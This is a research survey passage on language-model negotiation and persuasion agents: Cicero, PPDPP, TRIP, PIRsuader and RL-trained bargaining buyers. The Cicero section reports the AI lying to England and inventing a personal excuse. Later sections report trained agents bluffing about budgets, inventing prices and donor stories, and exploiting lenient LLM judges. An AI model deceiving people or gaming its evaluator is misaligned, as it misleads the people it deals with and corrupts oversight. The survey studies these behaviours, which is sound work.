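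Nobody had recorded the intents behind the human messages, so another model inferred them. It read the conversation up to a given message, followed by an invented exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, and predicted what those orders would be. The players' eventual orders would have been poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the model's predictions matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

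The developers trained the labelling model on a "truthful" subset of the games, which excluded the 5% of turns most likely to draw an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn" in the next turn. This made the labels reflect what a message said instead of what its sender secretly planned. The filtering did not remove the lies from the language model's own training data.

During a game, Cicero works as follows:

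1. For each other player, an imitation policy reads that player's conversation with Cicero and supplies the anchor. piKL combines it with learned values to predict the player's orders.
2. Cicero picks the orders for itself that maximise u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u is the expected score and λ is 0.003.
3. From the orders that the recipient is reasonably likely to give, it picks those that help Cicero most.
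4. The language model writes candidate messages from these two sets of orders, and filters reject the bad ones.
5. After each message sent or received, Cicero plans again.

The second step only weakly holds Cicero to what it has said. Suppose that, given the conversation, a person would give one set of orders with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05. The penalty on the less likely set is larger by 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007, so Cicero chooses that set only if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

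### What reinforcement learning trained

Reinforcement learning trained only two parts of Cicero: the network that estimates the value of a position, and a policy that proposes moves without reading any messages. The language model, the policy that reads conversations and the model that decides when to write all learned by imitation. Cicero never held a conversation during reinforcement learning, because simulating dialogue would have taken too much computation. The rewards therefore could not cause its language to drift or teach it which words persuade people.

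The self-play still had to account for private agreements between players. If France and Germany have been talking, for example, their moves tend to fit together. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore anchored all seven players to one joint policy, which imitates combinations of moves as well as each player's separate habits. This let self-play reproduce the effects of coordination without any messages.

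In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 32.0%. When the developers replaced the value network from reinforcement learning with one trained only on human games, the average fell to 25.8%. The 6.2-point difference directly measures what reinforcement learning added, although only against simulated players.

The same simulations suggest why training the messages in this way might have gone badly. Against the imitation agents, an agent's score depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent. Removing the intents or the filters did not lower the score and sometimes raised it, because more messages got through. The imitation agents had learned from the recordings that a player who sends many friendly messages is usually a friend. A language model rewarded for beating them would probably have learned simply to send many messages.

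### Rejecting bad messages

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and one absurd message could lose it an ally. Its developers trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones, such as ones with the wrong country or number of armies. Together, the classifiers caught 83% of nonsense messages in one expert-labelled test. In tournament games, they rejected 53% of the messages the language model wrote.

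A second check determines whether a message would make Cicero's planned orders look less likely. If so, the message probably contradicts the plan. This check rejected about 19% of messages in live games. In a test with only 20 contradictions, it caught 65% of them.

The filter that matters most for negotiation targets messages that are true but unwise to send. Because the dialogue model writes from Cicero's real plans, it may tell a neighbour that Cicero is about to attack. The planner predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and estimates Cicero's resulting score. If the estimates differ enough, it discards the worst three. Experts preferred the accepted messages to the rejected ones 62% of the time, so the filter still makes many mistakes.

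### Forty games online

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game and second among the 19 players with at least five.

Cicero's opponents did not know that one player in their game was a program until the developers told them afterwards. The developers kept it secret partly because, in an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to find the program so they could attack it. Only one player voiced a suspicion about Cicero, in a chat after a game.

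These results show that Cicero was a strong player, but not how much of its success came from talking. The developers did compare its final orders with the ones it would have given before each turn's conversations. They found that talking led to more effective support between Cicero and other players, though pairs of people still coordinated better.

### Good talk or good moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure communication separately from strategy. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and before each round of negotiation they recorded the moves every player planned to make. They could then identify persuasion by changes in those plans. For example, England has persuaded Germany if it suggests that Germany move to Sweden and Germany drops another plan to do so.

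Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. Winning 20 is well beyond what luck would usually produce.

| Who made the suggestion | Who received it | Suggestions that changed the recipient's move |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

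Cicero was thus about half as persuasive as a person per attempt, though it won most of the games. These players knew they were facing a program and became good at spotting it, so some of the difference may reflect distrust of a machine rather than the quality of its suggestions. The measure also counts only specific moves, so it misses conversations that keep an alliance together.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then had seven copies of Cicero play each other 180 times. Three copies in each game could send full messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. The best condition gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This is good evidence that Cicero gets little from talking to itself, but weaker evidence about people, because Cicero's developers had already found that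 extra messages hardly influence Cicero, and people may be easier to influence.

Together, the two studies suggest that Cicero won mostly through planning and that talking helped it find partners for good moves. Board play also seemed to matter more than arguments in the Catan tests with people.

Later work tries other ways to separate the effect of negotiation from the rest of play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any large language model play the full game. In one of its tests, the model plays a cornered France and has one round of negotiation to improve its standing with the powers allied against it, using a prescribed method such as reasoning. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassurance, then examines how they relate to success, though, as with the charity appeals, a tactic that accompanies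 success may not have caused it.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero's developers described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game records and called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had arranged the attack before it made the promise. On another occasion it explained a ten-minute server failure by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

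Cicero's design offers a less calculating explanation for both. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and the intent's later orders come from a model that imitates people. A promise about what France will do if England is attacked may therefore not reflect any plan. The language model writes what people tend to write in that position, and people in Diplomacy often make promises they don't keep, so staying close to human play doesn't prevent lying. The mention of a girlfriend was presumably imitation too. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, partly to stop the model from inventing personal details.

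This explanation matters less if deception means causing false beliefs, whatever produced them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes that view and classifies Cicero as deceptive even though its developers aimed for honesty. It notes that the filter for discarding unwise messages can hide a planned attack from its target. The classification seems right under this definition, because the filter favors silence about hostile plans and England was worse informed after talking to France.

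Selected transcripts can't show how often this happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flags were correct, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that Cicero broke its word more often than people did. People still suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lying, since recipients caught only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people told each other.

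People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of people's messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people, but both percentages are of all the messages people sent. Counting only the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people, a smaller difference.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value network to help players who receive proposals. It flags those that are likely to be deceptive by weighing what the proposer would gain from a betrayal against what the recipient would lose by trusting the offer.

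## A small planner that chooses the dialogue act for a large language model

Cicero's developers had to train their own language model to turn planned moves into messages. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT can already follow an instruction to make a counter-offer, so developers can leave it unchanged and train only a planner that chooses the instruction. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a planner, PPDPP. It uses RoBERTa, a small language model, to read the conversation and choose a dialogue act.

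### From an act to a sentence

On CraigslistBargain, the system plays the buyer. The planner picks one of 11 acts, such as asking a question, proposing a counter price or disagreeing with a proposal. Each act has a fixed instruction, such as "Please propose a new price or a new price range" for a counter price. ChatGPT receives this instruction with the item's description, the buyer's target price and the conversation so far, and writes one short sentence.

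The dialogue act doesn't include a price. In He and colleagues' system, the manager chose the amount as part of the act, as in *counter(245)*, but here ChatGPT picks the number, so reinforcement learning can't improve that part of the strategy. When Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with two open models, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, the buyer got better prices but fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT tends to name prices close to those already mentioned.

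### Practising with two models and a judge

In the supervised stage, the planner learns to predict the acts in recorded human negotiations. It then trains in 1,000 simulated conversations. One copy of ChatGPT plays the buyer, following the planner's instructions, another plays the seller, and a third serves as an LLM judge, whose verdict supplies the reward. Deng and colleagues call this self-play, although only the buyer's planner learns.

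After each turn, the judge reports whether the two sides have reached a deal and at what price. Its answers vary, so Deng and colleagues sample ten of them. A "deal" counts as 1 and "no deal" as −1, and the conversation ends successfully only if the average is 1, which requires all ten answers to agree. The reward is then

(deal price − listing price) / (buyer's target − listing price)

For the television, listed at $275 with a target of $192, a deal at $225 gives a reward of 50/83, or about 0.60. Each turn that doesn't end the conversation gives a reward of −0.1, and a negotiation that reaches eight turns without a deal ends with a reward of about −1. Here, 0.1 corresponds to $8.30 of the price, so another turn of haggling raises the total reward only if it lowers the price by more than that.

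Each act receives the total reward from its own turn to the end of the conversation, with almost no discounting. The planner's update is the usual policy-gradient step, weighted by this total, without a baseline or a KL penalty. (Like He and colleagues, Deng and colleagues print it with the wrong sign.)

Deng and colleagues also trained one planner for comforting a person with an emotional problem, using eight acts, and another for helping a student translate a sentence into Italian, using five. For emotional support, the judge answers "worse" (−1), "the same" (−0.5), "better" (0.5) or "solved" (1), and an average above 0.5 across the sampled answers counts as success. Nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, so a conversation can count as a success even if only one answer in ten is "solved".

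### What the supervised stage added

Deng and colleagues tested the planner with each training stage removed. The price measure is the reward formula above, except that a failed negotiation counts as 0.

| System | Deal rate | Price measure | Emotional support, success | Tutoring, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a planner | 38.3% | 0.159 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 0.228 | 73.1% | 79.6% |
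| Reinforcement learning only | 62.2% | 0.335 | 83.8% | 82.3% |
| Both | 61.2% | 0.338 | 84.6% | 84.1% |

The supervised stage made almost no difference when the planner was also trained with reinforcement learning. In bargaining, adding it raised the price measure by 0.002 but led to two fewer deals out of 188. It added one success in 130 emotional-support conversations and two in 113 tutoring conversations.

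Adding reinforcement learning to imitation led to ten fewer deals in 188 negotiations. This drop could be chance, but a tougher buyer would also tend to close fewer deals. The average price measure per completed deal rose from 0.34 to 0.55. Even if each failure counts as −1, the average improves from −0.11 to −0.05. He and colleagues' utility policy, by contrast, did much worse than imitation on that kind of average when it bargained with people.

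Several of the usual reasons for starting with imitation don't apply to this planner. The frozen language model keeps the sentences fluent, and bad practice conversations don't annoy any real users. Exploration is also easy because an untrained planner gives each of the 11 acts a similar probability and soon tries them all, while an untrained word-level policy would almost never produce a sensible sentence. Deng and colleagues expected the supervised stage mainly to speed up learning, and final scores can't show how quickly a planner learned.

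This system still relies mostly on imitation, because ChatGPT, which writes the sentences, learned to write from human text. The results suggest that with such a model writing the sentences, the planner needs little imitation training of its own to choose among a few dialogue acts.

### One model in three roles

In these tests, ChatGPT was the speaker, the seller and the judge in both training and the final evaluation. The planner could therefore learn what makes ChatGPT lower its price, and this would look like negotiating skill in the evaluation. The supervised stage taught the planner how people bargain with people, which may be more useful with a human seller than with ChatGPT. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether imitation would help in real negotiations. Switching the speaker to Vicuna or LLaMA 2 left ChatGPT as the seller and the judge.

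Deng and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 50 conversations per task. With ten samples, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was between 93 and 95 out of 100, compared with 88 to 91 for a single sample. Averaging also gave the planner a finer-grained reward, and the price measure fell from 0.338 to 0.262 when they calculated the reward from one sample instead of ten. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary conversations may be less accurate on a trained planner's, because training rewards the planner for whatever the judge overrates.

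They also had annotators compare the simulated users' messages with those of real people. In longer conversations, the annotators found ChatGPT's messages more natural in 36% of comparisons and the person's in 18%, with the rest tied. This suggests that the simulated users write fluently, but a simulated seller can sound natural and still give in too easily.

Annotators read the planner's conversations, but no one in this study bargained with it. The annotators preferred its conversations overall to those of three prompting methods, though in bargaining the planner beat the closest of these methods by only 27% to 21%.

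### Scoring the recordings and searching ahead

*Planning Like Human* changes both training stages. Its first stage weights each recorded move by an LLM judge's scores, so the planner minimises

L(θ) = − Σₜ Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where Q̂ is the total judged reward assigned to the move. A negative weight makes the move less likely.

In the second stage, the system practises with a simulated user but chooses its acts by Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries out possible continuations of the conversation, explores the promising ones more and selects the act it has tried most often. The planner learns from the resulting conversations.

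The first stage alone reached 86.9% success in emotional support and 89.4% in tutoring, compared with 73.1% and 79.6% for Deng and colleagues' imitation-only planner. Weighting the recorded moves therefore looks much better than copying them all equally, although the same kind of judge supplied both the weights and the test scores. After self-play, the improved first stage again helped only slightly. It raised success from 87.7% to 90.0% in emotional support, a difference of three conversations, and from 92.9% to 94.7% in tutoring, a difference of two.

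The finished system can also search during a real conversation. It does so when the planner's two most likely acts have similar probabilities, which it treats as a sign of uncertainty. Choosing an act by search can take 30 calls to the language model instead of three.

In bargaining, more search brought more deals but worse terms.

| Share of acts chosen by search | Deal rate | Price measure |
|---|---|---|
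| 0% | 74.5% | 0.411 |
| 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.310 |
| 51.4% | 94.7% | 0.312 |
| 100% | 97.3% | 0.273 |

The paper suggests that search settles early because it ends the dialogue once the benefit passes a fixed threshold. The planner without search averaged 0.55 per completed deal, the same as PPDPP, so its advantage over PPDPP came entirely from closing more deals.

With search at every turn, the system succeeded in 99.2% of emotional-support conversations, after an average of 2.13 turns. The paper calls such short treatment "clearly unrealistic" and attributes it to the judge declaring patients' problems solved too soon. It reports similar problems with PPDPP and says the judge's mistakes affect the training rewards as well as the final scores. Human judges could correct these mistakes but would cost too much to use throughout training.

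### Persuading patients to try insulin

*PIRsuader* (Gollapalli and Ng, 2025) adapts Deng and colleagues' design to people with type 2 diabetes who are reluctant to start insulin. In the study's 74 transcripts of hospital consultations, only 31% of patients were willing to try insulin by the end. Some feared lifelong injections, and others worried about the cost.

The transcripts had no act labels, so Gollapalli and Ng had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, turn each one into a case note on the patient's concerns and the doctor's answers. Two copies of the model then played patient and counsellor, choosing acts from a prepared list. In the supervised stage, the act predictor learned to imitate the choices of the model playing the counsellor. The list includes logical and emotional appeals and questions about the patient's concerns. Gollapalli and Ng left out tactics such as creating pressure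 or a sense of scarcity, which they considered improper for patients. A fixed list makes such tactics easy to exclude, but the language model can still write something misleading while carrying out a permitted act.

They then trained the predictor with PPO, using one of two rewards:

- **Human preferences:** Crowdworkers saw two possible replies from the counsellor and chose the more persuasive one. A reward model learned from the 493 pairs on which both workers agreed.
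- **Predicted willingness:** A language model continued the conversation by one message from each side, and another rated the patient's willingness to try insulin from 1 to 5. A classifier learned to predict this rating.

When a patient refused insulin, the crowdworkers tended to favour questions about the reasons for the refusal or its consequences over direct appeals.

Other crowdworkers rated excerpts from 78 simulated conversations, 26 for each version.

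| How the system chose acts | Patient more willing | Persuasive | Annoyingly persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| Trained on human preferences | 15% | 39% | 27% |
| Trained on predicted willingness | 31% | 45% | 12% |

The difference in willingness is about eight conversations against three, and a gap that large would appear about one time in six if the two versions were equally good. Annoying persistence fell from about 13 conversations to three, which is much less likely to be chance. This result is also useful because studies of real patients have found persistent suggestions among the least helpful approaches.

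The best version still made mistakes that its reward could easily fail to penalize. In one conversation, the patient twice asked to focus on diet first, but the counsellor soon suggested adjusting insulin to fit the patient's meals. Gollapalli and Ng attribute this to poor tracking of earlier refusals. Their willingness reward covers only one exchange ahead, so it does little to encourage planning across a whole consultation. GPT-4o-mini played every patient in the test, and Gollapalli and Ng say a study with real patients is the necessary next step.

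### Many simulated users

A planner trained with one simulated user can learn that user's habits. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested PPDPP with simulated users of different personalities, each told to resist persuasion with tactics such as questioning the charity's honesty. As a buyer, PPDPP reached a deal with 76% of the "open" sellers but only 31% of the "neurotic" ones, slightly fewer than ChatGPT did without a planner.

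Zhang and colleagues trained their own system, TRIP, with 40 simulated users. It also uses a language model to infer what the current user wants and may do next, and passes the result to the planner. They tested these two changes separately.

| Simulated users in training | Infers the user's aims | Deal rate | Price measure | Donation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (PPDPP) | No | 59% | 0.314 | 32% |
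| One | Yes | 58% | 0.351 | 44% |
| Forty | No | 70% | 0.388 | 51% |
| Forty | Yes | 69% | 0.410 | 55% |

Practising with varied partners helped more than inference did. It slowed learning during the first 400 practice conversations, but PPDPP, which practised with a single partner, later stopped improving and in bargaining got worse after about 600. That decline suggests PPDPP had begun to specialise in that partner.

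The test users came from the same 20 personality categories as the training users, which favours TRIP. The personalities also may not match real ones. PPDPP got donations from 18% of the agreeable simulated users and 47% of the open ones, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study, agreeable people were more likely to donate. Zhang and colleagues also tested with people, and report that TRIP clearly outperformed both PPDPP and ChatGPT alone. In that test, PPDPP reached more deals than ChatGPT alone but took more turns. One of TRIP's messages to a simulated user described the system as a parent who had given $100, so varied training did not stop the invented personal stories seen in earlier donation systems.

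Later planners train on simulated users whose personalities are designed for the task. *Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 kinds of donor that differ in income, compassion, decision style and how hard they are to persuade. PPDPP succeeded with 82.5% of the compassionate donors and 35.0% of the unsympathetic ones, while income made almost no difference. The paper's own method trains on all the personalities at first and then concentrates on the difficult ones. Annotators found that the simulated donors followed their assigned traits at least 95% of the time, but this does not show that real donors with those traits behave the same way.

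Some recent scores are so high that the simulated users are probably too easy. The planner in *UP-NRPA* (2026) uses a portrait of the user to search for a strategy. It averages 0.958 out of 1 on the donation task, even with users told to resist, and succeeds in every emotional-support conversation. By comparison, only 54% of the real people in Wang and colleagues' study donated. In *DiPS* (2026), a persuasion agent chooses among several dialogue policies. A version that learned this choice by offline reinforcement learning persuaded simulated residents in 90% of 50 conversations, compared with 88% for a language model with no such training. With the five residents not used in training, the language model did slightly better, at 96% against 92%.

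Changing a simulated user's description may not stop it from being too cooperative. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this bias and identified a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the user's role. Strengthening that direction made the simulator behave more like a user, but sometimes exaggerated the behaviour or overrode the individual user's description. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training the simulator itself to behave more like people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that the best test of a simulator is whether agents trained with it do better with real people. By that standard, Zhang and colleagues' human test is more informative than any of the higher scores from simulated users.

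### Planners for stronger language models

The benefit of a planner also depends on how well the language model negotiates without one. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested PPDPP with newer models on 100 conversations per task. They also trained their own system, CSTPO, which uses the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-14B. Scores run from 0 to 1.

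| System | Emotional support | Donation | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5 with PPDPP | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-14B with PPDPP | 0.540 | 0.350 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3-14B after imitation | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| CSTPO (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

PPDPP did not clearly improve GPT-5.5's performance on any of the tasks. A likely reason is that GPT-5.5 already chooses reasonable acts, so an instruction from a much smaller model adds little and may sometimes interfere.

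CSTPO uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to name an act and then write the sentence, without a separate planner. To separate the effect of the act from that of the wording, Ma and colleagues return to the same point in a practice conversation and try two acts with two wordings each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected score before the model chooses an act is 0.40. Two wordings of a counter-offer lead to scores of 0.50 and 0.70, an average of 0.60, so the counter-offer has an advantage of 0.20. If the expected score after the model chooses to counter is 0.55, the first wording has an advantage of −0.05. Training then makes the counter-offer more likely but that wording less likely. Without separate estimates for act and wording, reinforcement learning lowered the bargaining score from 0.440 to 0.389.

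Imitation contributed more here than it did to PPDPP. It raised Qwen's bargaining score by 0.087, and reinforcement learning added 0.051. Imitation may matter more when the policy also has to learn the wording, and half of the training conversations came from GPT-5.5. But Ma and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without imitation, so their result isn't directly comparable with PPDPP's.

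The simulated user keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and rules limit how far one message can change them. For example, an argument that the user rejects can't strengthen the belief it was meant to support. These limits should make sudden, unexplained agreement less likely. But the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, plays the user and judges the result, and no real users took part. Five graduate students compared finished conversations and found CSTPO more persuasive than GPT-5.5 alone in both donation and bargaining, but less natural.

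Ma and colleagues publish two conversations that show weaknesses in the judge. In one, a seller agrees to $3,000 for a home only if a later inspection goes well, and the judge records a completed deal with a value of 0.766. In the other, the system confidently tells an American who wants to travel that they qualify for a British visa scheme. The judge gives this conversation full marks because the user feels better and has a plan, although Ma and colleagues warn that the visa advice would need checking.

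## Large language models trained directly to bargain

Researchers now often train the whole language model to bargain, rather than adding a small planner to a frozen one. Lewis and colleagues did this in 2017 with a much smaller network. On each turn, the model typically writes free text for the other side and a formal move that a program can read, such as COUNTER, ACCEPT or QUIT. The program can calculate the reward from these moves without an LLM judge to decide whether there was a deal.

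### Self-play with GPT-3.5

A general-purpose language model can already hold a conversation, so it may be able to learn to negotiate without examples of people negotiating. Liao, Tomlin and Klein tested this on the game Deal or No Deal in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games, exchanging messages and then each submitting a division of the objects. The researchers kept the conversations in which a player scored above average, trained the model to imitate that player, and repeated the process up to ten times. This is a crude policy gradient that gives a weight of 1 to the imitated player's moves and 0 to all others.

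The model's average score rose from 0.4 points to 5.8 in self-play, and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. Almost all of the gain came from reaching valid deals more often. Before training, the model reached a deal in only 6.8% of self-play games, often because it invented objects or lost track of their value to it. After training, it reached a deal in 96.4%. Dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training, which suggests that the model learned to play the game correctly but not to bargain much harder.

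A short supervised stage raised scores nearly as much. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games, its score in games with people rose from 0.7 to 4.8, and two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7. In a strictly competitive version, where each player's reward was its own score minus the other's, self-play made the model better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve its results against GPT-4.

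### Four studies from 2026

Later studies started from models that follow the rules more reliably. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products listed on Amazon. Hua and colleagues used a method they call SocialRL to train a small model on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal and Craigslist bargaining. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, trained both sides of a conversation together in Deal or No Deal and car sales calls. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained seller models of four sizes to negotiate contracts.

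| Study | Model trained | Supervised stage on negotiations | Partner in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | None | Untrained copy of the same model | Share of the possible savings |
| Hua and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Only for two price-haggling tasks | Not stated | Quality of the final deal |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 and 9 billion | Only for car sales, from about 50,000 real calls | Another model that is also learning | Own score in Deal or No Deal; mostly the outcome in car sales |
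| Tabacof and Joglekar | Gemma 4, 2.3 to 31 billion | None | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Value of the contract, less small penalties |

Most of these models began reinforcement learning without a supervised stage on negotiations, because their general training had already taught them to write sensible sentences and follow instructions. None of the four studies had people negotiate with the trained models, so all the results below come from language models bargaining with each other.

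### Comparing four attempts at the same purchase

Hua and colleagues used PPO with a second network, called a critic, that estimates how much reward to expect. The other three studies used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. Instead, the policy negotiates the same scenario several times, and GRPO compares the results.

One of Liu and colleagues' products is a cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, and neither side knows the other's limit. If they make a deal, the buyer's reward is

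r = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

It is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost, and 0 if the buyer spends the whole budget or the negotiation ends without a deal. Suppose four negotiations over the cologne end as follows, with invented prices.

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $30 | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deal at $50 | 0.18 | −0.61 |
| No deal | 0.00 | −1.21 |

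The average reward is 0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.30. GRPO calculates each advantage as

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token that the policy wrote in a negotiation receives that negotiation's advantage. Training then maximises

Σ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A) − β × KL

where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip stops the policy from gaining by changing a token's probability too far in one update, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues set β to 0, so no penalty held their buyer close to its original language.

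All four negotiations are about the same cologne, so a generous budget or a cheap product can't make poor bargaining look good. But if all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. GRPO also can't reinforce a low opening offer if the policy never makes one.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If three negotiations end at $40 and one at $41, the $41 deal has an advantage of −1.73, which is a larger penalty than the one for the failed negotiation in the table.

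### Low offers and impossible deals

Liu and colleagues trained their buyer for 60 updates, each using 512 negotiations. Their program blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit if the seller model mistakenly accepted less. The program also ended a negotiation with a reward of −1 if the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 updates it learned to open much lower. During updates 12 to 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. After update 30 it lowered its openings again, but this time the deal rate stayed at about 90%.

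Liu and colleagues attribute this last stage to "advanced persuasion", but their sample conversation shows little of it. The trained buyer says it is on a tight budget and offers $10 for the cologne. The seller answers that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, the seller asks for $35, and the buyer says that $30 is the most it can pay, which the seller accepts. The buyer's only arguments are about what it can afford, and the last one is false, since its budget is $56. The buyer seems to get its price mostly through the low opening offer and the bluff. Having the buyer make the same offers without the accompanying text would show how much the words mattered.

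The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77 on new products, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. It closed about as many deals as GPT-5.4 but captured 84% of the possible savings, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4. Its reward fell to 0.41 when GPT-5.4 played the seller, so part of its skill was probably specific to the seller it had trained with. In the same test, GPT-5.4 earned 0.18 as the buyer. GPT-5.4 closed 91% of deals and the trained buyer closed 75%, but the trained buyer got much better terms.

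For some products, the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, so no price suits both. Liu and colleagues describe a graded penalty for overspending in these cases, but their formula always gives −1. Any price the seller can accept is far enough over budget to score −1 or lower, and the program raises lower scores to −1. Quitting scores 0. If the buyer quits in three of four attempts and overspends in the other, each attempt that ends in quitting gets an advantage of 0.58, and the one that overspends gets −1.73. During training, the average reward in these cases rose from −0.438 towards 0.

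The buyer learned to stop overspending. Liu and colleagues say it also learned to quit when no deal was possible, but those conversations remained longer than the others. Quitting and running out of turns both score 0, so the reward gave the buyer no reason to quit early. A small penalty for each turn would encourage earlier quitting, though it could also encourage early concessions, as Georgila and Traum suspected it did with their florist.

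### Where a supervised stage still helped

Hua and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations on Craigslist, but it did not improve the policy. Only 3% of the untrained buyer's opening offers were below its own target price, so it rarely tried the tactic it needed. That share was 71% after a supervised stage and 78% after PPO. In a negotiation with a $275 listing and a $209 target, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer opened at $150, rejected $250 and paid $190.

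Liu and colleagues' buyer also started by opening near its limit, but it learned to open low without any demonstrations. It was more than seven times as large as the model in the other study, and its size, bargaining partner and training algorithm may all have contributed, so the two studies can't show when a supervised stage becomes unnecessary.

The Craigslist buyer learned good and bad habits from the demonstrations. Before training, it revealed its target price in 52.7% of its messages. After the supervised stage it did so in 1.0%, but references to market prices rose from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%. The task provides no market prices, so the buyer invented at least some of them. PPO then made the buyer concede more slowly and use more phrases such as "final offer". The reward depended only on the final deal, so it did not discourage the invented prices.

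In Deal or No Deal, Hua and colleagues applied PPO directly to the general-purpose model. The trained policy failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a separate model trained only by imitation. In a similar game about dividing camping supplies, the general-purpose model conceded too much in 17.3% of games, compared with 29.4% after imitation training alone and 13.6% after PPO alone.

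The average score across the six tasks rose from 0.389 to 0.619, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.708 and scored higher than the small models on five of them. Skills carried over mainly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the score on another price-haggling task from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on meeting scheduling cut the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167.

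### When both sides learn

Wang and colleagues trained both sides because a frozen partner can't learn to resist a tactic that exploits it. The table's average scores for Deal or No Deal are out of 10 and count a failed negotiation as 0. They are calculated from the published agreement rates and scores per deal for the 9-billion-parameter models.

| Training partner | Agreement with GLM-5.2 | Score with GLM-5.2 | Agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Score with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agreement with a copy of itself |
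|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen3.5 | 79.4% | 2.9 | 59.6% | 1.9 | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.4% | 5.2 | 86.4% | 5.3 | 46.2% |
| Learning partner, agent A | 94.8% | 5.6 | 98.4% | 5.7 | 71.9% |
| Learning partner, agent B | 92.9% | 6.3 | 92.7% | 5.7 | 70.6% |

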